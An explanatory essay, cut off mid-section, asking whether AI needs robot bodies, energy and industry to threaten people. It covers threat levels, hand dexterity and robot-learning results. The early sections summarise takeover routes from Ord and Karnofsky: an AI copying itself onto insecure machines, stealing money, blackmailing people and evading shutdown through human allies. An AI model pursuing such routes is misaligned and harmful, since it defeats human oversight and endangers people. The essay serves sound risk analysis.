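# Whether AI has the physical means to threaten people: robot hands, energy, computing and industry

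## What an AI would need a body for

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs. The best known today are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which run on chips in data centres. They take in text, images and sound, and produce all three, along with computer code and commands to other software. To lift a box or replace a blown fuse, such a program needs a machine that can do the physical work or a person to do it. Embodiment means having or controlling a physical body through which a system senses and acts on the world. It matters to the long-running debate about whether advanced AI could one day kill very large numbers of people, or take control of the future away from humans, because people disagree about how much of that a program could do without a body of its own.

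Some writers think AI cannot threaten humanity without a body. Blair Fix, who writes the blog Economics from the Top Down, argued in *No AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) that without a body that can sustain and copy itself, the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is "precisely zero". He contrasts servers with people, who can digest food without understanding how because that ability evolved over billions of years. A server depends on people to design and maintain its power supply, and Fix thinks ChatGPT would last only a few seconds if they stopped the repairs and cut the electricity. The worst he expects is a rogue program that somebody unplugs. According to Georgia Tech's summary of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, public policy professor Milton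 Mueller holds that an AI could not escape human control without something like robots to act for it, a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes the opposite view in his book *The Precipice*. In the extract that Nautilus published as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he calls the idea that an AI would need robots to seize control a "major misconception" and blames it on Hollywood and the media. Without robots, an AI could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are exactly what it would need to take control. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by convincing millions of others to fight for them, not by personal strength. In one route Ord sketches, an AI hides thousands of backup copies on badly secured computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money, and then pays, blackmails or persuades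 people to work for it. Only after that does it try for something larger, such as new weapons or control over heads of government. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointing out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

Ord and Fix disagree partly because they mean different things by "body". Ord means hands, and an AI could easily use people's. Fix means something closer to a metabolism, which would keep the servers running and replace them when they fail. The two writers also imagine different catastrophes. Ord adds, in the fuller text of his chapter reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, that an AI takeover need not involve human extinction. Humanity could survive but permanently lose control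 of its future, in which case there would still be electricians to maintain the machines. Fix has in mind machines that would have to beat living things at survival and reproduction without human help.

### Four levels of threat

Other writers distinguish between these outcomes. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who argued in 2023 that the language models of the day could not threaten the human race, has since become more worried, though not chiefly about robots. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, he explains that an AI could not safely do without people until it ran the whole chain of its own production, from mining and refining to making chips, data centres and robots. Engineered viruses or a failure of the software in farm machinery could kill enormous numbers of people without that chain in place. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure,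 but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule over people without robots, or kill everyone and destroy itself in the process, but that it would need robotic infrastructure that runs without human help to rule a world with no people in it.

Four levels keep these claims apart.

- Level 1 is injuring or killing some people, from a single accident to an attack with many victims that leaves society standing.
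- Level 2 is causing mass death, on the scale of a terrible pandemic or a nuclear war. At the far end of this level everyone dies, a possibility that the research organisation RAND has studied.
- Level 3 is taking and keeping control of humanity while people still do the physical work.
- Level 4 is surviving and growing with no people left, the milestone that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026).

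An attack at level 1 or 2 has to succeed only once, even if the equipment behind it breaks down the next day. Levels 3 and 4 have to last, so someone or something must keep the power on and the machines in repair. An AI would not necessarily move through the levels in order. It might reach level 3 without killing many people, or bring about level 2 and be destroyed along with its victims.

Much confusion comes from words that cover several levels. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity, meaning that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Killing everyone belongs to level 2, or to level 4 if the machines carry on afterwards. Enslavement belongs to level 3, and the enslaved people would presumably be made to work.

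The term "extinction" causes a similar problem. Debating the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says that self-sufficiency, meaning level 4, seems to be a requirement for AI systems to drive humanity fully extinct. That makes sense for a system that must keep running to pursue its goals, since killing the people who run the power stations would shut it down too. It does not hold for a system that malfunctions or places no value on its own survival. Nor does it hold in the scenario Smith fears, where a human terrorist uses an AI to design and release the viruses, because a terrorist who wants everyone dead has no reason to worry about who will maintain the servers.

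### The physical work at each level

Six physical functions cover most of what a threat at any level would require: reaching a target, applying force, handling objects, staying powered, repairing equipment and making new equipment. Handling is separate from applying force because some tasks, such as threading a cable through a wall, take very little force but a good deal of control.

| Physical function | Level 1: harm to some people | Level 2: mass death | Level 3: control, with people still working | Level 4: survival and growth with no people |
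|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | Once, perhaps with a vehicle that already exists | In many places, or in a few if the harm spreads by itself | Wherever people resist; human enforcers can go there | Every mine, power line and factory; machines must get there |
| Applying force | One blow, shot or collision may be enough | Weapons, disease or hunger do the damage | People can supply it, or the threat of it | Machines must dig, lift, cut and fasten |
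| Handling objects | Often none | Some, to prepare an attack; human helpers could do it | Constant; people do it | Constant, and often with unfamiliar objects; machines must do it |
| Staying powered | For minutes or hours | Until the attack has run its course | Indefinitely; people run the grid | Indefinitely; machines must run the grid |
| Repairing equipment | None | Little | Constant; people do it | Constant; machines must do it, and must repair one another |
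| Making new equipment | None | Perhaps some weapons | Constant; people staff the mines and factories | Constant; machines must turn ore into chips, motors and more machines |

The last two columns list almost the same work, but people do it at level 3 and machines do it at level 4. Replacing those workers is the whole physical difficulty of level 4. There are many intermediate stages between the two levels. Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would need expert knowledge or could just follow instructions. A society that depends on a few thousand unskilled helpers is much closer to level 4 than one that depends on the entire present workforce.

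Fix's argument is strong at level 4 of the table, because a program that cannot get its servers repaired will not outlast the people who repair them, however intelligent it is. His argument is much weaker at level 2, where the attacker doesn't need to last. Fix would probably answer that the danger at that level comes from the humans who use the tool, as he says about hammers and nuclear weapons. That is a fair point about who is to blame, but the attack would kill as many people either way.

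The two sides' substantive disagreement is about level 3. Mueller argues that humans could lose control only if AI had robots and a power supply it maintained itself, which applies the conditions of level 4 to level 3. But rulers have always depended on other people's labour. This gives the ruled some leverage, which they can use only if enough of them agree to stop work and know where stopping would do damage. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of a shutdown would hinder AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to get round it, for instance by having human allies rent property and servers for them. Unlike a dictator, however, an AI might depend on a few data centres to keep running. The forum post on robotic infrastructure observes that people can live through a failure of the electrical grid, while such an AI would be exposed to power cuts, sabotage and air strikes. At level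 3, it would have to guard its data centres and their power supply for as long as it ruled.

### The parts of a robot

Where people are unavailable or unwilling, robots have to perform the functions in the table. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Its sensors can include a camera, which records light, an encoder in a joint, which measures the joint's angle, and a force sensor in the wrist, which measures how hard the arm is pressing. Its actuators, which are electric motors in most robots, turn energy into motion or force, as muscles do in animals. The end effector is the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup, a welding torch or an imitation of the human hand. A cable or a battery supplies the power.

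The computer runs the controller, the program that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators. The controller reads the sensors, calculates how far the arm is from where it should be and sends each motor a correction, often repeating this loop hundreds of times a second. Some of this computing can happen far from the robot. If an AI in a data centre steers a machine by radio, its body includes both the data centre and the machine, and both need electricity and repair.

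An industrial arm in a car factory shows how the parts work together. It stands on a fixed base and draws its power from the building. It commonly has six joints, which give the end effector six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. Three change its position and three change its angle. An engineer programs a path, and the arm repeats it all day with great precision. If a car part arrives ten centimetres to the left of its usual place, an arm with no camera or other sensor to locate it will close its gripper on empty air. An arm with a camera will also miss unless its program can find the part in the picture and work out a new reach. In that case the fault lies in the controller, because the motors, gripper and sensors are all adequate.

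Factories usually avoid this problem by making sure the part is always in the right place, often by having a person put it there. Lee notes that for most tasks a simple robot can do 90 per cent of the job if a human puts the box of parts next to it. In the table's terms, the robot applies the force and the human does the awkward part of the handling.

### Bad bodies and bad controllers

A remote manipulator puts a human brain in control of a robot body. Technicians use these devices to work with radioactive material. The technician stands behind thick shielding, watches through a window or on a screen, and moves a pair of handles while mechanical arms on the far side copy the motion. This is teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. The technician has a lifetime's practice with objects, so if they can unscrew a small cap by hand but not through the manipulator, the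 problem is probably in the robot body. The gripper may be too clumsy, the wrist may have too few degrees of freedom, or the handles may give no sense of touch.

Having a person control a robot can therefore help show whether the robot is limited by its body or its controller. If the person can do a job through the machine, the body is good enough for that job and only a controller is missing. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the body, a delay in the connection, a poor camera angle or lack of practice. A program trained on that particular machine might also get more out of it than a human operator, whose habits come from using a human body.

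Cotra also asks whether humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape, have bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards bad brains, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who think software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. Lee thinks the bodies fall short as well, and he judges a body by its battery life and durability as well as its fingers. For example, a robot that goes back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out has a bad body, however good its controller is.

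The answer affects how quickly robots could improve. A controller is software, so its owner can copy a good one to every compatible robot within hours, making many nearly useless machines useful at once, whereas a manufacturer has to build better bodies one at a time. The two faults are also hard to separate, because engineers train many controllers on recordings from robots' sensors. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate between Cotra and Lee, raised an argument she attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks that robots may lack the touch sensors needed to produce the training data. In that case, a bad body would be one cause of a bad controller.

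How good either of them has to be depends on the level. A crude body is enough at level 1, which only requires a machine that can hit somebody once. At level 4, both have to be good across thousands of different jobs, and durability matters as much as skill, since each robot that breaks down makes more work for another robot.

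## Hands and touch in people, animals and robots

Dexterity is the ability to grasp, turn and use many different objects reliably, including unfamiliar ones. Human dexterity comes from the hand's many joints, densely packed touch sensors in the skin, and reflexes that tighten the grip before a held object starts to fall.

### How a person holds a glass

The human hand contains 27 bones. *Neural bases of hand synergies*, a review of how the nervous system controls the hand, counts four degrees of freedom in each finger and four or five in the thumb. The wrist and the rotation of the forearm bring the total to 23 or 24. Half of the 36 muscles that move the thumb and fingers are inside the hand. The other half are in the forearm and pull the fingers through long tendons, so the hand can grip hard without being bulky.

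Two fingertips can hold a glass because friction opposes its weight. At each fingertip, friction can carry a load no greater than the grip force multiplied by the coefficient of static friction, μ, which is low for slippery surfaces and high for sticky ones. The smallest grip force that will hold is therefore:

minimum grip force = load ÷ μ

If one fingertip carries 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 grams, and μ is 0.8, that finger must press with at least 2.5 newtons. People usually add a safety margin of 10 to 40 per cent, according to Zangrandi, D’Alonzo and colleagues (2021) in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, so here they would press with between 2.75 and 3.5 newtons. A small jolt could dislodge the glass if they pressed less, while pressing much harder would tire the hand and might break the glass.

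People choose how hard to grip an object partly in advance, from how it looks and how it felt last time, and use touch to correct errors. They also tighten their grip as somebody pours water into a glass they are holding. Four types of nerve fibre carry most of the touch signals, and *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) estimates how many of each type serve the hairless skin of one hand.

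| Type of nerve fibre | Where it ends | Fibres in one hand | What it responds to during a grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting, type I | Meissner corpuscles | about 7,300 | Small movements of the skin, including the first slips at the edge of the contact |
| Slowly adapting, type I | Merkel cells | about 4,250 | Steady pressure and the depth of the dent in the skin |
| Slowly adapting, type II | Ruffini endings | about 3,200 | Sideways stretching of the skin |
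| Fast-adapting, type II | Pacinian corpuscles | about 2,200 | Fast vibration, as when an object slides freely |

As the load on a held glass grows, the outer part of the contact area begins to slide while the middle still sticks. The fast-adapting type I fibres respond to this partial slip early enough to trigger a tighter grip before the glass has moved. Zangrandi and colleagues describe two bursts of muscle activity after a disturbance. The spinal cord produces the first after 25 to 50 milliseconds. The second, at 50 to 70 milliseconds, is more flexible and also involves the brain. *Efficient tactile encoding of object slippage* (Willemet, Huloux and Wiertlewski, 2022) cites responses within 100 to 150 milliseconds, of which the central nervous system needs only about 15 for processing.

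The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres, as Corniani and Saal explain. A single fibre can branch to dozens of receptors, and the hand has more than 155,000 receptors of one type, the Meissner corpuscles. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, gives 17,000 as the number of receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. It takes these figures from a review of work by Roland Johansson, who has studied touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. The number of fibres is probably more useful than the number of receptors for designing a robot hand, since it is the number of separate signals that leave the skin.

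Two videos from Johansson's laboratory show a woman lighting a match with and without some of these signals. In the first, she takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, though she can still feel the rest of her fingers and the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match she finally grasps. Lighting it takes her about four times as long. Other experiments have found similar problems. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* reports that people who lose touch feedback often drop things even though they grip too hard.

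The match test involved only one person, and she lit the match despite having no chance to practise with numb fingers. The test is good evidence that fingertip touch makes such tasks faster and more reliable, but weaker evidence that they are impossible without it.

### Manipulation without human hands

Raccoons grip objects very differently from people. According to *How skilled are the skilled limb movements of the raccoon (Procyon lotor)?*, they cannot close their fingers around an object as primates do. They hold things between the fingers or against the pads of the palm, often use both hands, and turn an object by rolling it between their palms with little finger movement. They can still manage latches, lids, plugs and drawers.

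In *Do wild raccoons (Procyon lotor) use tools?*, Morton (2020) tested whether wild raccoons in North Carolina would use a stick to get food. He put the food out of reach in the middle of a narrow pipe fixed to a platform, and left two sticks beside it. Raccoons at 16 of 20 sites tried to get the food with their teeth or hands. None of them tried a stick, although most had inspected the sticks and Morton judged them physically able to push one into the pipe. Chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and members of the crow family have all solved harder versions of the problem. The comparison is rough, because the raccoons had no training and typically gave up after about 20 seconds. Captive raccoons have also learned to use objects as tools. Even so, crows can solve such problems with only a beak, so in this case the brain mattered more than the hands.

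Octopuses have no bones to brace against and do much of their hunting by touch. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms*, Gendreau, Boucaud and colleagues (2025) hid objects under an opaque dome and let 14 octopuses feel for them through openings. When the object was small enough to remove, the animals got it out in about 90 per cent of trials. They usually had three to five arms inside at once and held on to the dome with the rest. Around three-fifths of an octopus's 500 million neurons are in its arms, but *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* says that only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. The brain can start or stop a movement and leave most of the details to the arm. A sucker 3 millimetres across has tens of thousands of receptors, according to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, compared with a few hundred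 touch receptors in a similar area of human fingertip. But most of the sucker's receptors respond to chemicals, so an octopus partly tastes what it holds.

An elephant's trunk has no skeleton, yet it combines strength with precision. In the experiment described in *Maximum trunk tip force assessment related to trunk position*, a female African elephant lifted a 63-kilogram dumbbell with her trunk, and the setup may have kept her from lifting more. Elephants also use their trunks to pick up fruit and leaves. For *Elephant trunk tip musculature reflects species differences in grasping behavior*, Eigen, Ladenburger and colleagues (2025) scanned the trunk tips of three African savanna elephants and three Asian ones. African elephants have two finger-like points and pinch food between them. Asian elephants have one, with a thick bulb opposite, and tend to wrap the tip around an object. The Asian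 elephants also have more of the lengthwise muscle bundles that bend the trunk, which fits their wrapping grip. An earlier reconstruction of a calf's trunk put the number of muscle bundles at about 90,000, whereas a primate's hand has a few dozen muscles.

Elephant trunks and octopus arms show that a good manipulator can take several forms and does not need five fingers. But both are packed with touch sensors, so neither supports the idea that a machine could handle objects as skilfully with almost no sense of touch.

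### Grippers, suction cups and jointed hands

Most working robots have much simpler end effectors than any of these animals. The most common is the parallel-jaw gripper, which has two stiff fingers that slide together and apart. Brooks dates it to the mid-1960s. His company, Rethink Robotics, sold a version some fifty years later, and he says its only difference from the ones he used at Stanford in the 1970s was an added camera. The German firm Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Because its fingers only open and close, a parallel gripper can hold a part firmly but cannot turn it between them. To turn the part, the robot has to put it down and pick it up from another side, or move its whole wrist.

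Suction cups are the other common choice. A device called an ejector uses compressed air to create suction, and the cup needs only one reasonably smooth surface to grip. Suction cups suit cartons and parcels, and Brooks observes that online retailers have switched to soft packages that a suction cup can pick up faster than any other gripper.

Engineers have also built many hands modelled on the human one, with several jointed fingers. A hand with twenty joints can grasp objects in far more ways than a parallel gripper, but it needs more motors, cables and bearings, which must fit into a small space and survive knocks. Brooks judged that, as of September 2025, nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and none of the human-like hands had shown general dexterity. These hands do well in videos of a single task but perform badly when the task changes.

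A buyer would want to know how hard such a hand can pinch, what its skin can sense, how many grasps it lasts and what a replacement costs, none of which the buyer can tell from the number of joints.

### Brooks's argument that video is not enough

Programming a robot hand is difficult, so several companies hope to have hands learn from people instead. When Brooks wrote, the American humanoid maker Figure had just announced that it would train its robots on first-person videos of everyday human activity. According to press reports he cites, Tesla was fitting workers with helmets and backpacks that carried five cameras, and using the recordings to train its Optimus humanoid. The idea comes from the successes of machine learning, in which engineers gave a neural network huge numbers of examples and it learned the rules from them.

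Brooks accepts that this worked for turning speech into text, labelling images and producing language, but he argues that in each case people had first put the raw signal into a good form. For speech, engineers cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. For images, they kept neighbouring pixels together and used a type of network that recognises a pattern anywhere in the picture, a design inspired by studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time. Engineers break the text into pieces called tokens, of which English needs roughly 50,000, and turn each piece into a long list of numbers.

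These preparations were possible because people had long known how to record speech, pictures and text and present them to somebody else. A compressed telephone signal must contain what matters in speech, since the listener understands it. Brooks says nothing comparable exists for touch. Nobody can record what a mechanic's fingers feel while starting a screw thread and play it back later for someone else to feel. A video of the mechanic shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or what made them change their grip. Brooks concludes that a network trained on video alone lacks the information it needs to become dexterous, however much video it gets.

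He adds that many projects may be training robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual method produces a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings directly to the next motor commands. People seem instead to follow a plan in stages, using touch to adjust each stage and to tell when to start the next. He is more tentative about this claim, which he bases partly on his own experience.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. But he has built robots for decades and visited more than 100 factories, so his description of what hands do there deserves some weight.

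The argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Brooks objects to relying on ordinary cameras, and he told a reader who proposed other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, that he did not object to those. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that mounts a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's, touch sensors record each contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Most of his criticism would not apply to a company that trained its robots on such recordings.

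The analogy with language also supports Brooks's argument less well than he suggests. Many people once thought that a program could not master language from text alone, because words refer to things it has never seen or felt. Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him too. Another reader of his essay raised this objection and then answered that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while there is no comparable record of handwork.

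Touch may be easier to record than the count of 17,000 fibres suggests. Willemet and colleagues filmed the fingertip skin of 12 people while a plate slid under it and measured how the skin stretched and compressed. Using only six basic patterns of deformation, a program could judge with more than 90 per cent accuracy whether the grip was in the safer or riskier half of its safety margin. It was less accurate on people whose fingers it had not been trained on. The experiment covered only one finger on a flat plate, which is much simpler than buttoning a shirt, but it suggests that a robot could detect a coming slip with far fewer sensors than a person has. It also shows that a camera filming the skin can record some of the information in touch.

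### The reply that hands need not be human

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that hardware is not what holds back robotic automation. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and he thinks today's robot hands are certainly better than those. Skilled operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures under water and perform surgery. He expects factories to stop needing hands in many places, because a drill or screwdriver can be attached directly to a robot arm.

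The split hook shows that an intelligent user can do a great deal of useful, skilled work with a very crude end effector, provided that the user can choose the tasks and arrange the workplace. It is a slightly weaker example than Binder suggests, because the wearer opens a typical hook by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and so feels some of the force through the harness. Many wearers also have one natural hand for delicate work.

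Brooks and Binder agree more about the design of future robots than their headlines suggest. Brooks expects useful dexterity in humanoids to take more than a decade, but he also predicts that the robots people buy will have wheels, two-fingered grippers and suction cups, whatever their makers call them. The soft parcel in his essay is a small example of the redesign Binder has in mind. They disagree about whether a robot could soon walk into an existing workplace and take over a person's job as it stands. Brooks calls this fantasy, while Binder's forecast depends on it only until somebody has rebuilt the workplace.

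### A human mind in a robot body

Teleoperation partly tests both positions. If a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job. This does not prove that a program could learn the job from the same camera pictures, because the operator also draws on a lifetime of handling objects and remembers, for example, how a stuck lid behaves.

Folding laundry passes the test. Operators can do it with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and neural networks have learned it from recordings of the operators. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, explains that cloth is easy to handle because it needs little force at the wrist, a pinch is enough to pull and lift it, the operator can see whether the grip has held, and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm.

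Holson lists several things that the usual training rigs lack. They give the operator no sense of force at the robot's wrist, so a tight lid or a part that jams halfway in is likely to cause trouble. They seldom let the operator do more with the fingers than open and close them, which rules out most ways of fastening a button. They transmit no touch, so jobs that people do by feel, such as finding the right object in the inner pocket of a bag, become guesswork. From watching videos, Holson estimates that they are precise to within one to three centimetres, which is too coarse for plugging in a cable.

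Surgery shows that these limits don't apply to all teleoperation. A surgeon working through a robot needs much finer control than that, and gets it from purpose-built instruments and a clear view of a small area. The rigs that robot companies use to collect training data are cheaper and have to work for many kinds of task. Engineers have long been able to build a machine with a good body for one job, but neither Binder's examples nor Holson's laundry demonstrates one body that is good enough for thousands of jobs.

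People who wear motorised prosthetic hands have a strong reason to master them and years to practise, but Zangrandi and colleagues report that commercial hands still limit them. The hands can form only a few grips, and they return so little feeling that wearers have to watch and listen to what they are doing. This effort is one reason some people give up on their prostheses. Part of the problem is that wearers may have to close the hand by tensing an arm muscle that did not originally control the hand. An AI would not have that problem, because it could command each motor directly, but it would still not feel an object slipping unless its fingers had sensors.

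Slowness would limit a robot less than a person, because a robot could work around the clock. If it took four times as long over every job, like the woman with the numb fingertips, it would still do the equivalent of six hours of human work a day. Dropping things matters more. A robot can take three attempts to pick up a towel, but it may not get a second attempt with a live cable or a glass flask.

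Rebuilding workplaces for machines would spare robots many of these difficulties, and people could do the rebuilding while they still had the jobs. If AI systems lost their human workers before the rebuilding was finished, they would be left with pumps, fuse boxes and chip factories designed for human hands. Production lines are also easier to redesign than repair work, which may require reaching behind a leaking pipe to remove a corroded bolt.

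## How robots learn to handle objects, and how often they succeed

Engineers used to program a robot's movements one at a time, which doesn't work for corroded bolts because no two are alike. Most leading laboratories now train neural networks instead. People demonstrate a task, a network learns to imitate them, and the robot then practises. Robots trained this way can fold towels and make beds in homes they have never been in before. They also fail often, especially on long jobs, where more steps can go wrong.

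### Learning from demonstrations

The network is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Google introduced the term in July 2023 with RT-2, an image-processing language model it had trained to produce robot commands. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although its robot training data did not include her. The model recognised her from its internet training data and used what it had learned from robot data to move the can.

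The robot data starts with people operating robots. For *LA4VLA* (2026), researchers put one camera on the wrist of a robot arm and another nearby, then steered the arm by teleoperation through three tasks, such as sliding a book into a chosen place on a shelf, 100 times each. Such recordings pair the camera images with the movements the operator commanded next. In training, the network receives the images and the task instruction and predicts the movements. A program repeatedly compares the network's predictions with what the operator did and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

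Other companies record people working with their own hands. LiberAI (2026) uses gloves that measure how the hand moves, and the humanoid maker Figure collects video from phones and wearable cameras. Recording people requires no robot, but developers must then find a way to translate human hand movements into movements for a machine with different joints.

A contest entry shows in more detail what goes into such a model and what comes out. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, describe the system that came second in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which takes place in simulated houses. The model receives the instruction, the current state of the robot's joints, and images from cameras on its head and both wrists, including some from the previous two seconds. It produces 32 commands, spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. Each command consists of 23 numbers, which control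 the base, the torso, the arms and the two grippers. (Strictly speaking this is a world action model, a newer relative that also predicts the next few frames of video.)

Engineers call such a batch of commands a chunk, and this one covers about two seconds of movement. That is a long time to go without adjusting, because a person tightens their grip on a slipping glass within about a tenth of a second. Engineers therefore often run only the beginning of a chunk before replacing it with a new one. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general models for robots, published a method for keeping movements fast and precise while a large model is still computing.

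Computing the commands may take very little time. *World-to-Wrist* (2026) timed three models at between 87 and 120 commands a second, counting every command in a chunk. At 100 commands a second, a chunk of 25 takes a quarter of a second. The slowest model succeeded most often, in 70 per cent of attempts at three real tasks, compared with 54 and 42 per cent for the others. Slow computing therefore probably doesn't explain the other two models' lower success rates.

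Camera images can also be ambiguous. A robot at an open cupboard with an empty gripper may be about to take out a plate, or may have just put one away. To address this, He and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how far the task had progressed, and fed its estimate to the main model. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave its models a longer memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

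### Practice

A robot that only imitates people has little experience of its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets it learn from them. The robot attempts the task, a program scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to a good score more likely. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), this raised average success on four real tasks from 43 to 75 per cent and made the robot more efficient. The largest gain was on a task involving a cup, from 33 to 83 per cent.

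Training real robots takes a lot of human time, because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* reports that researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley handed most of this work to AI coding agents. Each of eight two-armed robots had its own agent, which wrote a program to judge success, had the robot reset the table and rewrote the training code between attempts. The robots succeeded up to 99 per cent of the time on single tasks such as cutting a cable tie. On a test called Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position, eight agents needed about two hours to reach full success, compared with five for a single agent. All three coding agents the researchers compared solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed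 on the real robots. The robot in *Achieve What You Imagined* succeeded only 49 per cent of the time on its own version of Push-T, so results depend heavily on the set-up.

In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a five-fingered robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. Its neural network had been trained in simulation by reinforcement learning and could handle only the cube. Researchers have since moved towards using one model for many tasks and robots. By September 2026 people were using GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, to slice cucumbers with a robot and to solve a Rubik's cube in simulation, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

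### What the 2026 tests found

Robots succeed most often at tasks they were specifically trained for. The start-up Generalist AI says that its model GEN-1 averages 99 per cent success on tasks where earlier models reached 64 per cent. According to The Robot Report, the company also claims that GEN-1 works about three times as fast as other robot models and needs only an hour of robot data per task. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for the project, says that GEN-1 stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded more than 200 boxes without anyone stepping in. GEN-1 fell short of 99 per cent on some complex tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

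Research papers tend to report lower success rates, even for simple jobs at a table. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 92.5 per cent for short tasks with one arm, and *FreshVLA* (2026) reports 84 per cent for four tasks after 30 demonstrations of each. Changing the kind of task can matter more than changing the model. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a baseline model succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts at two static tasks, such as covering a block with a box, but in only 29 per cent of attempts at two dynamic tasks with a tomato. The model attempted each task 40 times.

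Three other tests were harder because the robot faced something new or the jobs were long. Figure tested its model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes around San Francisco in September 2026. LiberAI had GPT-6 propose 60 tasks for its model Liber-0, which had trained on robot data but had seen no robot demonstrations of these tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge covers 100 household chores in a simulator and provides 200 human demonstrations of each.

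| Model and tasks | Attempts | Completed in full | What was new to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5: tidying up toys, folding towels, making beds | 420 | 56% | Homes, toys, towels and bedding |
| Liber-0: picking things up and putting them down | 200 | 63.5% | The tasks |
| Liber-0: other handling tasks | 200 | 34% | The tasks |
| Liber-0: long or especially difficult tasks | 200 | 10.5% | The tasks |
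| System of He and colleagues: 100 simulated chores | 2,000 | 41.2% | The test cases, but not the chores |
| GPT-6 Astra with notes drawn from the demonstrations: the same 100 chores | 100 | 37% | The test cases, but not the chores |

According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure required the robot to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each, or fold every towel so that its corners met to within an inch, with up to three minutes for each. Partial success counted as failure, and so did any attempt in which a person had to intervene for safety. The robot had learned all three chores beforehand, but in other places and with other objects. In one demonstration it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, as the Chinese outlet 智东西 noted in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Most people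 would need a minute or two. The results are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that they have had no independent peer review.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives robots one and a half times as long as people took on average, or about nine minutes for a typical chore. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 0.26 on a scale that gives credit for partly finished chores. A year later, he and colleagues scored 0.615 with twice as many chores and a tighter time limit. That is fast progress, though all of it is in simulation.

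Independent tests on real robots are scarcer because they are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) had evaluators at seven universities and institutes compare seven models in pairs, in more than 600 episodes. The resulting ranking is trustworthy, but it does not show how often the best model will drop something. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed the layout, lighting and robot set-up for 18 real tasks, and added 42 simulated ones. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated part. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it led because it excelled at tasks that reward general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, though it struggled with precise handling. Another model might have come first if the test had included a few more precision tasks.

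### How small failures add up

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

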